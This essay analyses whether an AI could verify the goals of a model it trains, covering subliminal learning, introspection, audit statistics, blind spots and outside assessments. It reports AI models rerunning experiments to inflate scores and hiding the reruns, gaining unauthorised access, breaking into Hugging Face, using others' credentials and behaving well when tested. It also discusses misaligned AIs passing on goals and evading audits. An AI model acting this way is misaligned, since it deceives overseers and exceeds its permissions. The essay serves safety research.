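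An unintended goal can also go unnoticed when nobody is hiding it. The agents that learned to collect keys instead of opening boxes were trained on levels with more boxes than keys, where both goals led to similar behaviour. A cleverer observer watching the same levels would have seen the same behaviour.

A weaker student may also be worse at describing itself. *Introspection Adapters* measured how often models of different sizes, when fitted with its adapters, correctly described what they had learned in fine-tuning. The rate was 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it was below 10% at every size. A teacher might therefore have to work out a very small student's goals with little help from the student.

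### Traits in a list of numbers

An AI teacher might have made its student from a copy of itself, or both might have been trained from the same earlier model. This could make the student's activations easier for the teacher to interpret and the student more likely to end up with the teacher's goals.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, studied how well models interpret related models. They trained several models to read a pattern in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and describe the text that produces it. Another model used each description to predict where in a text the pattern would be strongest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, multiplied by 100. On a kind of activation not used in training, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7, the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8, and the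 unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

The best reader of a small model was the model itself or a close variant of the same size. A teacher larger than its student is in the same position as Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model that read the small one less well. The teacher could train a copy of the student to read it, but so could a human team. Natural language autoencoders already work this way, since they start as copies of the model they describe.

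In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, without mentioning owls, and the copy came to prefer owls too. The preference didn't transfer when the teacher and student were built from different models, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student.

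A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 1. Somebody turns a copy into an owl-loving teacher by raising b to 1.2, which also changes the teacher's answer from 2 to 2.2. The student starts from the original weights and trains to match that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 raises both to 1.1. The student now gives the same answer as the teacher, and its liking for owls has risen to 1.1.

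An unrelated model might give the same answers about numbers, but its liking for owls might equal a − b. The same training would raise both of its weights, a and b, by 0.1, so its liking for owls would stay at 0.

The reasoning extends to larger networks. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table showing how a slight change in each weight affects each of the model's answers. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent on the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, with step size η, its own change Δ_S approximately satisfies

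Δ_S · Δ_T = 2η‖JΔ_T‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the questions are about. In the example, both sides equal 0.02. Real training takes thousands of steps, though, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the original theory assumes only one.

Liking owls is very different from having a goal, but more complicated traits can also pass through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including a habit of cheating at chess by tampering with the state of the game. In each case below, the student started from the same model as its teacher.

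| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat at chess | numbers | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (original model) |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (male names) |
| Counted letters correctly | answers to unrelated requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (original model) |

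The French habit resembles the behaviour of network A, which reports faults only if somebody will check. The student learned a behaviour and its condition from data that contained neither French nor names. For the chess and French results, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. A student that trained only on the teacher's text also picked up some of the French habit, but from 50 times as much data.

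A shared starting model isn't strictly necessary for traits to transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. When students trained on the teacher's numbers, this transfer was much weaker than between pairs from the same model. Among students in the Pythia family whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points for same-model pairs and 0.8 points for unrelated pairs. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Most of the models were small, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours.

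### Passing on a goal without checking it

Subliminal learning gives some support to Lifland's suggestion that an AI has an easier target than human developers do. An AI might give its student something like its own goals even if it couldn't put them into words, but it would still have to check whether this had worked.

The result is hard to predict. The researchers used the same method for all three students in the French experiment, but the share of prompts with female names that the students answered in French ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal this difference, because the data consists of numbers.

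Testing the student could mislead the teacher too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for wolves to a Qwen model that had a standing instruction that it was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers about animals mentioned wolves, but only 0.9% did when the instruction was that it was Qwen. A teacher that tested its student only under the second instruction would have concluded that the preference had not been passed on.

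Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA and found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. But Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a much smaller model and still found it. So it isn't clear how much subliminal learning happens in ordinary distillation.

A teacher could look for the trait inside the student instead. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students of a steered teacher learn the direction that researchers used to steer it, so their activations shift the same way. But the students learned the direction even when their behaviour didn't show the trait, so finding the direction in a student would be poor evidence that the student acts on the trait. Dubiński and colleagues also found that one direction can't reproduce everything a student learns. On one of their tasks, a direction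 fitted to the task did as well as the student on familiar inputs but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

Flaws that the teacher doesn't know about can pass to the student in the same way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) treats these flaws as the main danger and proposes a method for finding them without knowing in advance what they are. Human developers could use that method too, and they could use subliminal learning itself by distilling from a model they trust.

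### What a teacher knows about its own goals

Human developers usually check a model against a written description of how it should behave. An AI teacher can use such a description too, but if it wants its student to share its own goals, it has to know what those goals are. It might avoid needing to know them by giving the student the goal of serving the teacher, roughly as Agent-4 does with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. It would then have to verify that the student had that goal.

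*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 on whether Anthropic's models can report their own internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about a word, such as "justice", and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, as an artificial thought. The prompt explained that a thought might be injected and asked whether the model noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, then identify the word correctly.

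At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. But when Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

Other researchers have found weaker evidence of introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was odd but often named the wrong concept, typically guessing a common word such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, on the tasks it examined, a simple probe that saw only the model's input did as well as the model itself. If so, a model can succeed on those tasks without any special knowledge of what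 happens inside it.

These experiments are also only loosely related to goals. An injected thought is a large, sudden change that lasts for one conversation, whereas a teacher's goals would have been there all along. *Introspection Adapters* compared these situations in a test of two hidden behaviours. Models described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of their answers when they acquired them after the researchers had trained the adapter. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already present in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter.

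The adapter had a similar problem with the model that tries to please its grader. The model's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, but not its goal of getting high scores. An AI with this much self-knowledge could list many of its habits without knowing the goal behind them.

A teacher could also train a copy of its student to be more honest. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model tasks with secret objectives. In one, it had to teach a user about a topic while getting the user to reveal an email address. It also had instructions to keep the objective confidential.

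When the researchers asked about hidden objectives, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having one, while the trained version almost always did. The trained version's F1 score was 0.98, where 1 would mean it confessed whenever it had a hidden objective and never when it didn't. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Giving the model a harmless cover story to tell made no difference on three of the four tasks.

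However, the secret objectives were written in the model's instructions, so to confess, it only had to stop lying about a text it could read. The training also made the model report its instructions whether or not it had followed them. A model might not be able to put into words a goal that came from training, and honesty wouldn't help it report a goal it didn't know about. Human teams can also use this training, including on the AI teacher.

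An AI teacher may have one advantage over a human team, which is the ability to predict its own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on self-knowledge mixed, but it describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. A teacher with this ability could predict what it would do in an untested situation, and it would know whether its answer was honest. Human researchers could ask it the same question but might get a false answer. The teacher could use its prediction to decide what to look for in its student, though it would still have to find out what the student would do.

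People have trouble with self-knowledge too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes classic experiments in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes. But a human team doesn't have to rely on introspection, because its members can write down what they want from a model and argue about it.

### Working without permission

An AI teacher that trains a student openly can use its company's computers, and the company's researchers can then see the same results. If it works in secret, it will probably have far fewer resources than the researchers.

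Some of the best methods need a lot of compute. Training an NLA for one layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes 576 chip-hours, so a teacher with 3,000 spare chip-hours could cover five layers. Researchers trained the main version of the introspection adapter on six categories of behaviour, for which they had made 598 fine-tuned models. Making hundreds of models without anybody noticing would be difficult. It would also be difficult to store all of a student's checkpoints, or to train control models to compare it with.

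One advantage of secrecy is that the teacher doesn't have to convince anyone else that it is right about its student, so it can do without certification. It might also accept a fairly high risk of being wrong if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

### Would the methods stay the same?

The comparisons above assume that the teacher's methods are no better than those of 2026. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 solves interpretability and uses what it has learned to build Agent-5. If a real AI did this, most of the comparisons would no longer apply.

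The research group Epoch AI tested a small part of this in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, a test of whether an AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

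Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if you ignore that its method slowed training down a lot. Its small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Newer models that had evidently memorised the paper still failed to match its results.

When Sol and Fable 5 made little progress, both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would produce a better score. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. An AI teacher that kept inspecting its student until one inspection found no problem would make the same mistake, and with no human checking its work, it might rely on the result.

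One task is a narrow basis for a forecast, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But inventing an interpretability method for goals may be harder than inventing a training method. Epoch's task came with a score that the models could try to raise. There is no comparable score for finding unplanned goals, because nobody knows which ones a model actually has.

A better method would also give an AI teacher an advantage only while the human team lacked it. If an AI invented one while working openly for a company, the company could use it too. The advantage would last only if the AI kept the method secret or if people couldn't follow or check it.

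### AIs that check their successors

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) that humans may not need to solve the whole problem themselves. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth's worry that if humans don't know how to align powerful AIs, they may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and an AI trained on their judgements will repeat their mistakes.

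Clymer proposes training AIs in how to improve their beliefs, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. Developers could then check whether the AIs make superhuman forecasts or rediscover important results missing from their training data. He argues that if such AIs are earnest in the way most people are at work, trusting their research is no worse than trusting people's.

They would also have to stay that way as they took on harder work and helped build their successors. Clymer imagines a varied population of AIs whose members go wrong at different times. They monitor each other's behaviour, use tools such as lie detectors, and fix any problems they find or report them to humans. Humans only have to make sure that this self-correction works at the start.

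Self-correction is essential. If each generation had a 95% chance of getting the next one's goals right and nobody repaired mistakes, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Repairs could raise this a great deal, provided the AIs don't all have the same flaw. But because of subliminal learning, AIs that descend from one model and train on each other's outputs might come to share a flaw that none of them recognizes as a flaw.

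One commenter objected that Clymer's essay treats AIs as either earnest or scheming, when an AI might have no settled idea of what it wants, or its goals might depend heavily on its surroundings. The commenter expected a group of such AIs to be chaotic, with nothing to steer it back to the goals its developers intended. Clymer replied that human institutions are also full of people with messy and conflicting goals, yet often move in reasonable directions over time. He added that Claude already seems to care about the law more than most people do.

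The commenter answered that a model trained to act as if it cares about the law will do so whether or not its goals are stable. I think this is the stronger point, and it is the same difficulty as with networks A and B. We know a good deal about how people's goals change because there have been so many people, but we have much less experience with AIs, whose goals could change in ways that no person's would.

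Clymer says that the plan fails if the first AIs are egregiously misaligned, for example if they pretend to seek the truth only while doing so earns them approval. Developers would have to rule this out before handing anything over, so they would have to verify the goals of at least one generation of AIs themselves, with the methods available at the time.

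## How confident can a teacher be after a clean audit?

If an audit finds nothing wrong, either the student has no bad goal or it has one that the audit missed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of each. It needs three numbers: the chance of a bad goal before the audit, the share of bad goals the audit catches, and the share of harmless students it wrongly flags.

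The following figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Imagine 1,000 students, of which 100 (10%) have a bad goal. The audit catches half of the bad goals and gives a false alarm for 5% of the harmless students. So 50 students with bad goals pass, along with 855 harmless ones, and the chance that a student with a clean audit has a bad goal is

50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%.

In general, if p is the chance before the audit, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the chance after a clean audit is

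p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

An alarm from the same audit would be far more informative. It would raise the chance that the student has bad goals from 10% to 53%, since the audit flags 50 students with bad goals and 45 harmless ones. Confidence after a clean audit depends mostly on the detection rate. Eliminating false alarms would only lower the chance of bad goals after a clean audit from 5.5% to 5.3%.

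| Share of bad goals the audit catches | Chance of a bad goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 15% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.12% |

Lowering the figure to 0.1% requires a detection rate of just over 99%. The 15% in the first row is about what the best agents achieved on the reward-pleasing model without access to its training data.

It would also be hard to show that an audit was this good. An auditor would have to find the flaws in 299 different model organisms in a row before we could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of flaws like those. If it found the flaw in all 56 AuditBench models, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 95%, and those models have only 14 different flaws between them.

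Nobody knows the probability of a bad goal before the audit either. If it were 1%, a clean result from the audit that catches half of bad goals would lower it to 0.5%, and if it were 50%, to 34%. A teacher could estimate this probability from earlier students it trained in the same way, but only if it had found out what their goals were.

### Ten clean audits

Repeating the audit would make a teacher more confident if the audits were independent, so that missing a student's bad goal once made a second miss no more likely. With the same error rates as before, a student with a bad goal would pass all ten of ten such audits about 0.1% of the time, and a harmless student would pass them all about 60% of the time. Ten clean audits would therefore reduce the chance of a bad goal from 10% to about 0.02%.

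Ten clean audits are far less reassuring if the audits share a blind spot. Suppose a fifth of bad goals are invisible to every available tool and never set off an alarm. Of the 1,000 students, 20 have such a goal, and all 20 pass all ten audits. About 539 of the 900 harmless students also pass, so the chance that a student who passes has a bad goal is 20/559, or 3.6%. It would be 2.2% if students with invisible goals set off false alarms as often as harmless ones. An eleventh audit with the same tools wouldn't lower either figure.

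Human developers already rely on checks that share a blind spot. In December 2026, OpenAI explained how it measures alignment and acknowledged that it can't test a model in every possible environment. It uses fixed sets of test tasks, but models are getting better at recognising them. It also removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them while another model imitates the responses of any software tools. Inconsistencies in those imitated responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. A student that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might therefore pass both kinds of check.

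Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being tested, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored higher on the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models. But a ranking isn't enough for a teacher, because even the highest-ranked student may have a bad goal.

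OpenAI also monitors its models during training and real work. The monitors can miss things, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI can't see what the model would otherwise have done. To find failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. Their methods differ from the fixed tests, which makes a shared blind spot less likely, but agents built from similar models may still overlook the same things.

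Audits can also fail for more mundane reasons, such as incomplete data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic found three of the cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic discovered this set while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for safety risks.

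Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude reviewed only 2% of the transcripts, so it couldn't catch anything the first scan missed in the other 98%. Finding all four known cases is also consistent with a detection rate of just under 50%.

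A clean audit is weaker evidence of good goals if the teacher has trained the student to pass it. In the example with 1,000 students, the first audit flags 95, of which 50 have bad goals. Suppose the teacher retrains all 95 until they pass, which removes 25 of the bad goals and only hides the other 25. All 1,000 students now have a clean audit, but 75 of them (7.5%) have a bad goal, compared with 5.5% of those remaining if the teacher had discarded every student it flagged.

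In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises the same problem with real models. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

### One flaw in a thousand copies

Suppose the teacher needs 1,000 workers, and each audited student has a 5.5% chance of a bad goal. If it trains 1,000 students separately and their flaws are independent, about 55 will have bad goals, and the other 945 can help catch them. If it makes 1,000 copies of one student, the average number of bad workers is still 55, but there is a 94.5% chance that none of them are bad and a 5.5% chance that they all are.

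Human organisations rely on different people having different flaws. A bank might require two employees to approve every large payment. If each had an independent 5.5% chance of being dishonest, both would be dishonest only 0.3% of the time. With two copies of the same model, both would be dishonest 5.5% of the time, so the second approval would add little protection. People can also conspire or share bad incentives, but two randomly chosen employees are much less alike than two copies of a program.

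Running many copies of a model also makes its rare behaviour happen more often. Suppose a student sabotages its work once in a billion prompts. One copy that handles 1,000 prompts a day would do this about once in 2,700 years, but a million copies would do it about once a day. An audit with a few million prompts would almost certainly miss the sabotage.

Copies can encourage each other too. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent, who recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued because the task was impossible and because of "peers doing it".

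One advantage of using copies is that if one misbehaves and the teacher finds out why, the teacher has learned something about all of them and can replace them together. With 1,000 different students, it would have to investigate each one. The advantage holds only if the teacher notices the first failure and can recover from it.

### What developers can say about their own models

A company that releases a model also makes many copies of one student. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It gives four arguments, based on the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment of them. The report rates such misalignment as "unlikely" on the basis of two of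 these arguments, and only "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of the other two.

The stronger conclusion therefore depends on combining weaker ones, and blind spots matter as much here as they did in the ten audits. For instance, if models tend to behave well in tests, that could distort both the assessment of the current models and Anthropic's experience of earlier ones. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

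The report instead claims that the expected harm is low for severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Network A's failure to report unchecked faults depends on context in this way. A company could correctly judge that such a flaw would do little harm and still not know whether its model has one.

METR published an outside review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring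 was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. The review's reasoning still matters for an AI teacher. If a student is too weak to do much harm, the teacher may not need to know its goals, but that reassurance disappears as the student gets more capable.

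Capable models may also be harder to audit. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). He thought keeping up would take new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

### Letting outsiders look inside

To certify a model's goals, its developer would also have to convince people outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. These include many of the records that a trainer has and an ordinary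 auditor lacks.

Each organisation has a narrow task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That study could find blind spots in the tests that OpenAI can't find by running them again.

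Apollo Research has the task closest to verifying goals. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the mechanisms for controlling them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will ask whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. If nobody could detect that reasoning, finding no attempts during OpenAI's internal use would be much weaker evidence that there were none.

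Critics object that the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

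Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but considers them far short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. He points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-level access. That access is still at the company's discretion, whereas bank examiners follow strict standards of independence.

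An assessor who can't see some records is in much the same position as a teacher whose tools can't detect some goals, because more work on the visible records doesn't reduce the risk from the hidden ones. Apollo has therefore secured the right to say publicly which questions it couldn't assess and how any redactions affect its conclusions. Readers can then judge how far to trust a clean result.

More access also produces more material than people can read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, says in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An AI teacher would have full access to its student without needing permission,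 but it might have to rely on similar agents.

### Why interpretability may not close the gap

A deceptive AI can choose its words, but faking the computation that produces them should be much harder. Interpretability therefore seems like the natural way to catch what behavioural tests miss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

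Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research won't produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent systems are safe, through interpretability or any other method. One of his reasons is that if researchers find no circuit for deception, they can't easily show that they haven't missed one. It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule one out.

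Nanda still wants interpretability to be part of a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, alongside black-box methods. He thinks people have criticised black-box methods for being unreliable without holding interpretability to the same standard. The portfolio might also include monitoring a model's written reasoning and setting up "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

The calculation with invisible goals supports using a portfolio of tools. After ten clean audits, the chance of a bad goal had leveled off at 3.6%. If a new tool caught half of the goals that the old tools couldn't see, one clean result from it would reduce the chance to 1.9%. A mediocre tool with different blind spots can therefore reduce that chance more than a hundred repetitions of a good one would.

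Nanda was also writing about systems far more intelligent than the people checking them, while a teacher's student is usually weaker than the teacher. He was more hopeful about earlier systems in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that if we get the early stages right, we can be fairly confident a system isn't sabotaging us.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. The teacher would then not need to prove that the omitted 0.1% was harmless.

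Others in the discussion doubted that this was practical. One wrote that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Another pointed out that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry hidden information in exactly how strongly each concept is active, so the "understood" part might include things nobody understands. Even an explanation that covered 99.9% might consist of many small rules that make sense individually but have unexpected effects together.

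Another commenter argued that detection doesn't need to be perfect. On this view, an AI that understands what people want will either help make its successors more aligned or pretend to while passing on its own goals, so developers only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would be much easier to determine, but measured deception can fall when actual deception hasn't. If a student deceives its teacher in 8% of cases and the teacher catches half of them, the teacher measures 4%. If the student gets better at hiding and the teacher catches only a quarter, the measurement drops to 2%, although the student is as deceptive as before.

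A person can beat a far stronger chess player who starts without a queen, so one commenter in the discussion wondered whether safeguards might give humans a similar advantage over a superintelligent AI. Another replied that everyone agrees a large enough advantage would work, but nobody knows how large it has to be. A chess program trained to play without its queen still performs at the level of a strong human player. A teacher examining a weaker student has both this kind of advantage and greater skill, though this helps only against a student that is trying to defeat the audit.

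A researcher who compared the field to neuroscience argued that easier access and more experiments wouldn't solve the basic difficulties of explaining a brain. The researcher worried most that people might make dangerous decisions because they believed their tools caught everything. A teacher can guard against this by measuring what its tools miss before it relies on a clean result.

### Going ahead without knowing

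A teacher doesn't have to verify a student's goals before it uses the student. Suppose that a student with good goals is worth 1 to the teacher, one with a bad goal costs it 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the chance of a bad goal is p, using the student is worth

(1 − p) − 10p,

which is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. With a 10% chance of a bad goal, the teacher should wait. After one clean audit that catches half of bad goals, the chance is 5.5% and the teacher should go ahead. So a weak audit can be good enough to change a decision, even though one in 18 of the students that pass it has a bad goal.

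A misaligned teacher that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to gain from waiting. If doing nothing has a payoff of −5, it should use the student whenever (1 − p) − 10p > −5, that is, when p is below 6/11 (about 55%). It would go ahead without auditing the student. Salib's argument that AIs would refuse to build successors they can't trust is therefore weakest for an AI in this position.

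A regulator would have to count the harm to everyone else. If the harm from a bad student is 1,000 times the benefit from a good one, the acceptable chance of a bad goal is about 0.1%, and a single audit would again have to catch about 99% of bad goals. The regulator would also need evidence for the numbers in the calculation, while a teacher acting alone can use its own estimates.

Nobody can supply those numbers with much confidence yet. Cotra warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AIs would try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Work on standards has begun. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that defines four levels of assurance for AI audits. The framework comes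 from AVERI, an organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January.

A teacher that goes ahead at 5.5% has decided that the risk is worth taking, but it can't count on the student's goals in situations it can't test, as it could if it had verified them. It could make a good outcome more likely by giving the student less power, for example by limiting it to tasks where another program checks every result. That would reduce the harm a bad goal could do without showing whether the student has one. If the teacher later gave the same student control of the teacher's computers, the risk might no longer be worth taking, even though the evidence about the student's goals hadn't changed.
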